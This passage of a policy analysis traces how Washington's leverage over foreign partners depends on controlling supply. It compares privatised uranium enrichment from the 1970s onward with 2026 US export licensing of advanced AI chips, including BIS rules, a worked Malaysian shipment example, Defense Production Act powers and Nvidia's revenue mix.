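Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the commission, was not very worried about losing foreign orders. In *Opening Statement*, Ray (1974) told Congress that American enrichment was a bargain because its price still reflected the construction costs of the 1940s and 1950s. She said customers might be exaggerating their needs to lock in that price, and she saw "little value" in "seeking foreign trade at any price". Her view was reasonable for a business, but cheap fuel also gave foreign utilities a reason to accept the conditions attached to it. Raising the price or turning customers away therefore hurt the United States diplomatically, which the commission's accounts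 did not show.

### The plan for private enrichment

In September 1974 the White House ordered a review, National Security Study Memorandum 209 (NSSM 209), of who should own future enrichment plants. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that officials had designed recent policy mainly to attract private investors, generally without first studying how it would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In its memorandum, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 209* (1974), the agency warned that the United States was losing the "compelling safeguards leverage" that came with long fuel contracts. Some buyers might also turn to Canadian reactors, which need no enriched fuel and are harder to inspect.

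In December, the interagency NSSM 209 Study Group finished its report, *U.S. Policy on Enriched Uranium*, which says that the case for private plants was mainly domestic. Building all the new capacity itself would cost the government a net $7–9 billion by 1985. Existing policy also held that enrichment was an industrial process and that industry normally built its own factories. The group described three options and left the choice to the President.

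| Option | Who would build the new plants | Net federal cost to 1985 | Expected effect on foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep seeking private entry | Companies, if they committed themselves by June 1975 | Avoids the $7–9 billion | More months of doubt about US supply, and less control over expansion |
| Defer private entry | The government for the next two plants, then companies | $4–5 billion | Confidence returns soon, and supply stays responsive to diplomacy in the near term |
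| Abandon private entry | The government | $7–9 billion | The most responsive to foreign policy |

The first option depended on Uranium Enrichment Associates (UEA), the only group close to building a large plant. UEA began as a joint venture of Bechtel, Union Carbide and Westinghouse. Union Carbide and Westinghouse withdrew during 1974, mainly for financial reasons, leaving Bechtel, an engineering company, to look for new partners. UEA proposed a plant that would cost nearly $3 billion and have a third of the combined capacity of the government's three plants. It was discussing part-ownership with investors in Japan, Iran and West Germany, but they would have no access to the secret technology.

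American utilities disliked UEA's terms, and foreign customers would not sign before the Americans did. Officials therefore considered government help, including a promise to buy some of the output, a guarantee of UEA's debts, and an agreement to take over the plant if the company failed to finish it.

The study group saw some diplomatic advantages in private ownership. A commercial enrichment industry would pursue foreign customers energetically, and a larger market share would bring more reactors under American conditions. A quick commitment by UEA would also help restore confidence in US supply. The State Department added in its own analysis that some buyers might prefer dealing with a company because the relationship would be free of politics. That would help sales, but it would conflict with the government's aim of attaching political conditions to them.

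The group expected private plants to add little proliferation risk. Export controls, secrecy rules and international inspections would apply no matter who owned the plant, so a company could not lawfully sell enriched uranium to a buyer the government had ruled out.

The group was more worried about what Washington could no longer arrange. Companies would decide when to expand, which would make it harder to plan joint plants with partners. Private owners might refuse customers who looked risky, even when the government wanted to supply them. Washington would also find it harder to offer a partner a shorter contract or an earlier place in the queue. A large private industry could complicate talks with other supplier governments about stricter safeguards.

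These two judgements are compatible. A government can deny supply by forbidding a sale, but to coerce a partner it must also be able to promise that supply will continue, which it cannot easily do if it does not own the plant. Customers of UEA, for example, wanted a federal guarantee in case the company failed to finish its plant.

The State Department thought foreign confidence depended less on who owned the plants than on whether the United States would soon build enough capacity. It still considered government construction the best option for foreign policy. For the longer run, it preferred a public corporation under close policy control to private industry, even if private ownership proved workable. That preference is unsurprising, since the department had an interest in keeping influence over supply. Its point about capacity is harder to discount, because the loss of confidence it described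 happened while the government owned every plant.

In April 1975 Robert Seamans, who headed the Energy Research and Development Administration, recommended rejecting UEA's plan. In a letter that the Ford library keeps with Ray's testimony, he objected that the company would carry little of the risk while the government's liabilities might reach $3.8 billion. Customers would have to pay "hell or high water". Seamans wanted the government to enlarge the Portsmouth plant and help several companies develop centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it and use about a tenth of the electricity. President Ford still sent Congress a bill to support private enrichment, but it never passed.

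Private suppliers could also fail to deliver. In September 1975, Westinghouse announced that it would not deliver natural uranium it had promised to utilities. It had sold much more uranium than it had bought, and then the price rose. Nearly all the affected customers were American, but Swedish utilities also lost deliveries.

### The end of the monopoly

European governments had been planning their own enrichment before the United States stopped taking new orders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1970 to build centrifuge plants, and a French-led group founded Eurodif in 1972. European utilities had also begun signing contracts with the Soviet Union, for deliveries starting in 1974. Neff and Jacoby attribute these moves partly to a suspicion that Washington was using its control of fuel to help American reactor companies. US privatisation policy strengthened this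 suspicion, because it meant the fuel supply might itself come under commercial control.

At the end of May 1974, the commission's Brussels office expected European requests to fuel only seven reactors. A month later it had received requests for 33, perhaps because Urenco had fallen behind schedule and the oil crisis had led France to plan more reactors than Eurodif could fuel. The Europeans were turning back to the United States just as it ran out of capacity. The arms control agency and the State Department thought that American policy had hastened the European projects, although they mostly cited the order of events as evidence.

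The monopoly ended gradually. In 1977 the three government plants still served every American reactor and most foreign ones, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Policies and Operations* (1977). Two years later, US government contracts met about 90 per cent of demand outside the centrally planned economies. But Urenco had made its first commercial deliveries in 1976, and Eurodif was about to begin and planned to reach about half of American capacity quickly. American capacity was due to reach 27 million units of enrichment work a year, and a large reactor then needed about 100,000 units for its annual refuelling. The Soviet Union was expected to supply western Europe with about as much enrichment as the United States over the next few years.

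Demand then fell far short of the forecasts. By the early 1980s it was a buyers' market, and GAO found that the American enrichment plants were running at about 40 per cent of capacity. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) explains that US law required the enrichment programme to recover its costs, which conflicted with some of the Department of Energy's attempts to compete. In 1989 the department charged $117 per unit. The European producers charged their own partners more but were willing to charge less elsewhere, and GAO reported that the Soviet Union had probably offered American utilities $60 to $65.

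In the first section's model, a rival supplier reduces D, the partner's loss if American supply stops. If the chance of a cutoff is still 0.6 after refusal and 0.1 after compliance, but D falls from 100 to 50, the expected benefit of complying falls from 50 to 25. The partner values its policy at 30, so it now refuses, even though Washington may be as willing as before to cut supply.

The US government owned the enrichment plants, but its strict 1973 contracts further weakened the threat of a cutoff by unintentionally helping its partners build fuel reserves. Customers ordered fuel years ahead for reactors that they then finished late or ran less than planned, so unused fuel piled up. By 1979 many utilities in industrialised countries held enough to last a year or more. Neff and Jacoby estimated that an interruption in enrichment might take several years to have much effect on a country's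 electricity supply.

### A private company buys Russia's warheads

In 1974, the NSSM 209 group rejected Representative Craig Hosmer's proposal for a United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which was meant to move the government's plants into private hands. The group agreed unanimously that Hosmer's version would not serve government policy adequately. The State Department objected that the bill gave foreign-policy agencies no say in how the corporation was run. In 1992, Congress created a government corporation with the same name, and in 1998 the government sold it to investors.

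By then USEC had a diplomatic role as the sole American agent for a uranium deal with Russia. In 1993 the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, after Russia had diluted it to reactor fuel. The deal made the uranium unusable in weapons and gave Russia money it badly needed. USEC bought the fuel under a commercial contract and periodically renegotiated the price with the Russian seller. Between June 1995 and October 2000 it paid $1.6 billion for slightly more than a fifth of the total, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

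Privatisation gave USEC a conflict of interest in this arrangement. USEC also sold enrichment from its own plants, and every Russian delivery replaced work those plants could have done. If Russian fuel cost more than USEC's own production, shareholders would gain from buying less of it, which conflicted with the government's aim of eliminating the warheads. If Russian fuel cost less, shareholders would gain from buying it and running the American plants less, which conflicted with the government's aim of keeping a healthy domestic industry. Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatising USEC largely because of this conflict.

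In June 2000 USEC announced that it would close the Portsmouth plant the following year, citing world overcapacity and weak demand, according to GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium*. The closure left Paducah as the country's only working enrichment plant. The Russian purchases gave USEC another source of fuel to sell, but they were not the only cause, since the American plants used old technology and faced cheaper competitors.

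The agreement survived the conflict. Both governments had to approve changes to the contract, and in 2002 they approved a market-linked price formula. Russia delivered the full 500 tonnes by 2013. The case shows that a government can use a private company for a long diplomatic task if it keeps control of the terms. It is weaker evidence that the government can protect its other interests, such as keeping domestic plants open.

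USEC tried and failed to replace its old technology, went bankrupt, and re-emerged as Centrus. In *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, Wald blames the decision to sell the company, arguing that no private company could bear the financial and political risks that governments bear for USEC's main competitors. This argument is persuasive about USEC's final years, but the decline began under public ownership, with the closed order book and the delay in adopting centrifuges.

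By the end, the government depended on USEC because international agreements required the United States to use domestic enrichment technology for military purposes, and USEC was the only company that used it. In 2012 and 2013 the Department of Energy transferred uranium to USEC, partly to support the company's work on new technology, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014). GAO reports that the United States still lacks a fully domestic enrichment capability. As a result, the country, which once supplied nearly all of its partners' enriched fuel, now has to buy some of its own from abroad.

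### Westinghouse against KHNP

In October 2022 Westinghouse sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), South Korea's state-run reactor operator, and its parent company in a federal court in Washington. KHNP was trying to sell its APR1400 reactor in Europe, where Westinghouse was a rival bidder. Westinghouse argued that the design contained its technology and that KHNP therefore needed permission from the US Department of Energy to export it. Westinghouse was using a rule meant to control the spread of nuclear technology to fight a competitor.

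In September 2023 the court dismissed the suit because only the government could enforce the rule. Westinghouse appealed, and the companies settled in January 2025 (Ko, 2026, *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package*). By then Westinghouse was Canadian-owned. Brookfield, a Toronto investment firm, holds 51 per cent, and the uranium producer Cameco holds the rest.

Westinghouse had lost in court, but the dispute still hurt KHNP because a government about to spend billions on a reactor does not want a supplier whose right to export is in question. KHNP therefore had a strong reason to settle. KHNP signed its contract for two Czech reactors in June 2025, five months after the settlement (Lee 2026, *KHNP, consortium fail to agree on Czech nuclear plant contract*).

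From Seoul's perspective, good behaviour could not have prevented this dispute, which came from relying on American technology. Westinghouse had not accused South Korea of seeking weapons, and Washington was not demanding a change of policy. Ko concludes that the settlement removed an obstacle to South Korean exports but also showed how exposed they were to patent-style claims and US regulation. That exposure could still give Washington leverage in a future dispute, because the Department of Energy's authority over the technology did not depend on Westinghouse winning. But a partner that has paid a company to settle an export-control dispute has less reason to believe that satisfying the US government will be enough to protect its exports.

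The settlement now affects dealings between the two governments. In autumn 2026, the US Department of Commerce outlined a framework under which up to $120 billion of South Korean investment would go into eight reactors in the United States, six of a Westinghouse design and two APR1400s. The framework is non-binding, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026). *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean investors would also have an option to buy 5 to 10 per cent of Westinghouse at a discount if it goes public.

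Washington and Seoul both want the two APR1400s built in the United States, but the South Koreans would need a one-time waiver from Westinghouse, a private company, under the 2025 settlement. Cameco expects the accompanying package of licences, services and fuel contracts to be worth about $2 billion to Westinghouse for each reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026).

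## What a licence lets Washington do to a private supplier

The court that dismissed Westinghouse's suit held that only the government could enforce the nuclear export rule. The government also decides who may export AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled goods and run a licensing system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations.

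The Act gives BIS more freedom than most federal agencies have. BIS can change its rules without first publishing a draft for comment, and companies have little chance of overturning its decisions in court. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce used this authority in November 2026 to impose a major new rule without notice. Chip exports need no agreement for cooperation and no waiting period in Congress, so Washington can cut off a partner's chips with less procedure than it needed to cut off reactor fuel in 1975.

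### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company is building a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and orders servers containing 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors. The rules in this example are those in force in December 2026.

The seller first classifies the goods. Entry 3A090 on the control list covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the strictest category. A B200 chip can do about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, well above that threshold.

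The chips come from a TSMC factory in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. US licensing still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with US technology or software.

Next the seller checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and three matter here: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Malaysia is in none of them. Until 19 November 2026 the Malaysian company could have bought its chips without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences worldwide. The November rule now lists Malaysia as a destination that needs a licence.

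The seller also has to find out who owns the buyer. It needs a licence to sell to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company operates. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May. If the Johor data centre belonged to Microsoft, the seller would need no licence but would have to report the sale. The actual buyer is Malaysian, so the seller has to apply for a licence.

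The last check is on the data centre's own customers. Under the November rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. At 36,000 TPP per chip, that is about 333 B200s, or a third of this order. A Malaysian operator that rented half its chips to a Chinese internet company would exceed the threshold.

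The seller normally applies to BIS through an online system, naming the buyer, any intermediaries, the end user and the intended use. The Malaysian government has no formal part in the process. South Korea had at least signed the agreement that governed its fuel, whereas a partner that buys chips usually depends on a permission Washington has given to someone else.

Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to decide an application or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case can go to a committee chaired by Commerce, then to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the President. The process should end within 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant.

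The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve the sale on detailed conditions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which deals with certain chips for China, limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could attach similar screening terms to the Johor shipment.

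A licence normally lasts four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. American control also continues after delivery. If the Johor operator later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold, it needs its own licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

### The November 2026 rule

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most of the rule took effect on the day it was published.

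| Part of the rule | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Five named countries | A licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has a US headquarters or parent | 19 November 2026 |
| Restored country groups | A licence for chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as before the AI Diffusion Rule | 19 November 2026 |
| New supply to data centres serving Chinese companies | A licence above 12 million TPP, anywhere in the world | 19 November 2026 |
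| Data centres already serving such companies | A licence to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Goods already on their way | A conditional exemption from the new requirements | 30 days |
| Public comments | | Until 19 January 2027 |

The country groups include both US partners and adversaries. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) lists Afghanistan and Belarus among the affected countries, but also Bahrain, where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters. The other Gulf monarchies are in the same groups. The rule mostly restores an older requirement for these states, but the requirement is new for the five named countries.

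The control on data centres closes a gap that BIS left open. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips for that use, although the rental itself still does not count as an export. BIS reviews each application on its merits. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres that function as one, because the rule counts them together. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

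The rule also makes it harder for the five countries to find a substitute. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips they make for outside designers fall under the AI chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves designers in countries that need a licence with fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A Singaporean start-up that designs its own processor to avoid buying from Nvidia may therefore still need American permission. In the earlier model, this keeps D, the partner's loss if supply stops, from falling.

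Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that US-headquartered companies are exempt from the licence requirement on condition of monthly reports. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The partner's economy can still rent computing, so the threat applies mainly to companies and ministries that want to control their own chips.

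The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term a recent executive order substitutes for artificial intelligence.) This attribution is unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

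The credit may show that the White House can act quickly when the licensing agency is slow or reluctant. If the White House can write the rules, a presidential threat is more believable to a partner. But the credit may also show a divided government, and Norris's conditions for controlling companies include a united one. A partner has less reason to trust an assurance from any one agency when agencies disagree in public.

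Most of the rule is meant to deny controlled items to China, but part of it is an open threat to third countries. Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule's summary does not explain what a country must do to be removed from the list.

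Malaysia may already be adjusting its policy. 박 (2026) notes in the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the new requirement is not a ban, and that Malaysia said on 12 November it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. Malaysia said this a few days before the rule came out, when reports of tighter controls were already circulating. The timing fits Miller's argument that the prospect of sanctions has more effect than the sanctions themselves. But Malaysia also has its own reasons to regulate an industry that uses a lot of power and water.

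### Rules that change after the purchase

Frequent rule changes weaken assurance. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies began asking whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed about a year later that it did.

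That guidance let genuine data-centre operators go on using and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Less than six months later, the November rule gave operators with large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served such customers are contestable. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give this objection some weight, although law firms have clients to defend on this point.

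A Malaysian operator that relied on BIS's published opinions when it signed a Chinese customer is in much the same position as the partners whose nuclear fuel terms Congress changed in 1978. The operator may well get its licence, but the next buyer will reasonably expect some chance of losing supply even if it complies.

### Four powers over a supplier

A government can forbid a company to make a sale, attach conditions to the sale, order the company to make it, or own the company. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission had all four powers over enriched uranium, subject to its contracts and to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the first two over AI chips. The table relates each power to the two beliefs a partner must hold for coercion to work.

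| Power | Makes a cut after refusal more believable? | Makes supply after compliance more believable? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Yes | Only as a promise not to use the power |
| Attach conditions | Somewhat, because breaking them can end the licence | Somewhat, if the terms favour the partner |
| Order | Very little | Yes, for goods the company can make or obtain |
| Own | Yes, with a controlling stake | Yes, within the company's capacity |

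A licence permits a sale but does not require it. Nvidia could hold a licence for the Johor shipment and still sell the chips to an American customer that offers more, or deliver them a year late at a higher price. The partner could therefore be left without chips even though BIS had done everything it promised. The NSSM 209 study group had a similar worry about private enrichment plants.

Licence conditions can partly make up for this. The January 2026 rule on China requires the seller to certify that its exports will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This makes serving Americans a condition of selling to China, though it does not order Nvidia to serve them. Washington could in principle do the same for a partner, by licensing sales to one country only if the seller had met its commitments to another. The method works only while the seller wants the export licence,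 so it would not work on a company that is content to sell at home.

The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

#### Ordering a company to supply

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the closest Washington has to a power to order a company to supply a customer. Title I allows the President to require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence and to fill them before other orders. BIS, which can block Nvidia's exports, runs this system for industrial goods, so it could also require Nvidia to fill a particular customer's orders first.

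The Act's definition of national defence includes military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation, so it can cover some foreign buyers. Lawyers could probably argue that it covers a partner's military data centre, and perhaps a power company's, but a commercial cloud business in Johor would be much harder to justify. The government has not publicly used the Act to send AI chips to a partner.

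Even a valid order would have limits. A supplier may not charge a priority customer more than others, but it can generally refuse one that will not pay its regular price. The Act does not authorise price controls without a separate vote of Congress, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. An order to Nvidia would not bind TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan. Moving a partner up the queue would also delay another customer, most likely an American hyperscaler that would complain to the same officials.

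Such a conflict arose during the pandemic. In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked the Act to get protective masks from 3M, and asked the company to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected and warned of humanitarian consequences. Within days the two sides agreed that the company would import 166.5 million masks, mostly from China, and could keep exporting. The company's resistance protected Canada better than any American promise did. The case also suggests that in a shortage, when a partner would most need supplies, the government will use its power to order them for its own population first.

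Congress has since added a title to the Act that works in the opposite direction, giving the government another power to forbid private transactions. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would implement that title by requiring Americans to report some foreign technology investments and barring them from making others.

#### Owning part of a company

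In August 2025, half a century after it tried to leave uranium enrichment, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the largest American company that makes its own advanced processors. It paid $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, out of grants it had already promised the company under earlier programmes.

The terms of its stake in Intel gave Washington very little control. It took no seat on the board and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote its shares as the board recommended. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel if the company's ownership of its factory business fell below 51 per cent. The warrant makes selling the factories more expensive, which may help to keep an alternative to TSMC in American hands, but it does not let officials tell Intel which customers to supply.

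Washington's stake in Intel gives the US government little leverage over partners, because Intel sells few of the chips they want for training large AI models. The stake will matter more if Intel's factories begin making large numbers of advanced AI chips for other designers.

Intel warned investors that having the US government as a shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it earned 76 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Foreign buyers might see the company as an arm of the US government, and regulators might treat it as subsidised. European utilities had similar suspicions about American fuel in the 1970s. As a shareholder, the government also gains when Intel sells more, so the stake gives officials a small reason to approve exports they might otherwise hold back.

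### Who is using the chips?

All these powers depend on knowing where chips go. A few lorries can carry a shipment of AI servers, and once the servers are running, nobody outside the data centre can easily tell who is renting them. BIS therefore relies on sellers to check their customers. Many controls, including the new one on data centres, apply when a party has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a party's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller that ignores obvious warning signs risks a large fine, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

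The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows the difficulty. US officials suspect it of diversion, which means moving controlled goods from an approved buyer to one who could not lawfully buy them. At the time, a company in Singapore could generally buy advanced AI chips without a licence unless its ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. BIS therefore had no application to examine before such a sale, and Nvidia had the best records of what had happened.

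According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement mentions no charges against Megaspeed.

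By this account, the request for Nvidia's records came at least four months after the investigation opened, and Nvidia stopped selling only after that request. The departments issued the statement to answer press criticism and used it to praise their own work, so they were unlikely to dwell on delays. The dates still suggest that Nvidia's checks did not stop the sales before the government began investigating.

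Other claims about the case are allegations. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. According to Stan, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting a personal relationship with her. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the investigation. None of this establishes that Nvidia knew of any diversion or that its contacts changed the outcome. It does show how heavy a burden the system places on a seller, which has to investigate a customer whose orders may be worth billions to it.

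Diversion matters for coercion as well as for denial. If chips leak easily through neighbouring countries, a partner under threat can hope to buy them the same way, so a cut would hurt it less. Poor information can also lead Washington to punish the wrong party. Singapore's police took part in the June 2025 inspection, and Singapore was among the five countries that came under the licence requirement 17 months later. Other governments deciding whether to cooperate will notice that helping did not keep Singapore off the list, although American officials can fairly answer that help with one case does not remove the wider risk of diversion.

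### A small office with a long queue

In the mid-2020s, BIS had roughly 600 employees to handle licensing and enforcement for all the goods it controls. It received close to 40,000 licence applications a year and took around six weeks on average to decide one, with longer waits for China. In 2024, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia, where four of the five newly listed countries are.

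More recent evidence points to longer waits, although it mostly concerns China. In an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, many member companies reported long delays in getting licences. According to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82 per cent of affected companies said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already provide the goods. The council represents companies that want to sell more to China, and the figure covers many products that are easier to replace than an advanced AI chip. Still, the same bureau now handles applications for Malaysia and Brazil.

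The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) capacity may not grow to match. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from both parties to proposed cuts in the bureau's budget. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that Commerce is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training for exporters has slowed while fines have risen. Sellers therefore have to do more of the checking with less official advice, and cautious ones may avoid smaller companies in partner countries.

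A government can apply pressure quietly by delaying a licence. Officials can leave an application unanswered, so they do not have to announce a cut or defend it to Nvidia's supporters in Congress. But if compliant partners wait just as long, a partner cannot tell whether a delay is a response to its own conduct.

A licensing backlog is one of the unrelated supply problems that weakened the threat in the first section's model. With that model's original numbers, the threat stops working once the backlog alone gives every buyer a 40 per cent chance of not getting the chips it needs that year. To restore the threat, Washington would need enough licensing officers to approve a compliant partner's chips quickly.

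## How foreign sales revenue shapes what companies and Washington want

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was about 75 per cent. A company that earns so much on each sale has an obvious incentive to fight an order to stop selling, and the argument that private ownership weakens US leverage relies heavily on that incentive. The strength of the incentive depends on where the revenue comes from and who else would buy the chips.

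### Where the revenue comes from

Nvidia reports its revenue by the country where each direct customer is headquartered. The table combines annual figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* with half-year figures from a quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 mostly covers calendar 2025.

| Revenue, $ billion | United States | Taiwan | China and Hong Kong | Other | Total | China's share |
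|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 31.5 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 2.1 | 60.9 | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 130.5 | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 149.6 | 42.3 | 19.7 | 4.3 | 215.9 | 9% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 123.8 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 177.8 | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell by more than half in two years, mainly because sales to American customers nearly quintupled. In the first half of fiscal 2027, each of Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for about twice as much revenue as all its Chinese customers combined.

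Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its customer has its headquarters, which may be far from the data centre that uses the chips. If an American server maker sells servers with Nvidia chips to a company in Johor, Nvidia counts its revenue from those chips as American. Most of its Taiwanese revenue comes from companies that assemble servers for others, and Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026.

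Until late 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address, which was even more misleading. On that basis, China accounted for $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and Singapore for $23.7 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. When revenue is sorted by headquarters, China's figure for the same year is $25.0 billion, and Singapore is included in an "Other" category that totals only $4.4 billion. So at least $19 billion of the sales billed to Singapore went to companies based elsewhere.

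Even Nvidia's revenue from China is hard to interpret. Customers based in China and Hong Kong spent $7.9 billion with the company in the quarter to July 2026. But sales to China of the H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip that Washington allowed there, made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). That is under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion may include gaming processors, networking equipment and goods for Chinese companies' operations abroad, but Nvidia does not publish a breakdown.

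Nvidia's accounts do not show how much it earns from chips that run in partner countries. The "Other" column, at 1.4 per cent of revenue in the latest half-year, far understates this revenue, because partners buy through Taiwanese assemblers and rent from American cloud companies. Any claim that Nvidia could or could not afford to lose a particular partner is therefore partly a guess.

### From the H20 to the H200

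Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China so that it would fall below the 2023 US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even this chip there. Nvidia had already built or ordered large numbers of H20s, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

In August 2025 the Trump administration offered to let Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, resume selling certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reports. They did not, and by late October the licences had produced only about $50 million in H20 revenue, 15 per cent of which would have been $7.5 million. Colette Kress,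 Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to a call summary on the blog climateerinvest (2025). Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December President Trump went further and offered to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review them case by case. The rule in the Federal Register covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 scores about 16,000 and qualifies, while the B200 from the Johor example, at 36,000, remains off limits to China.

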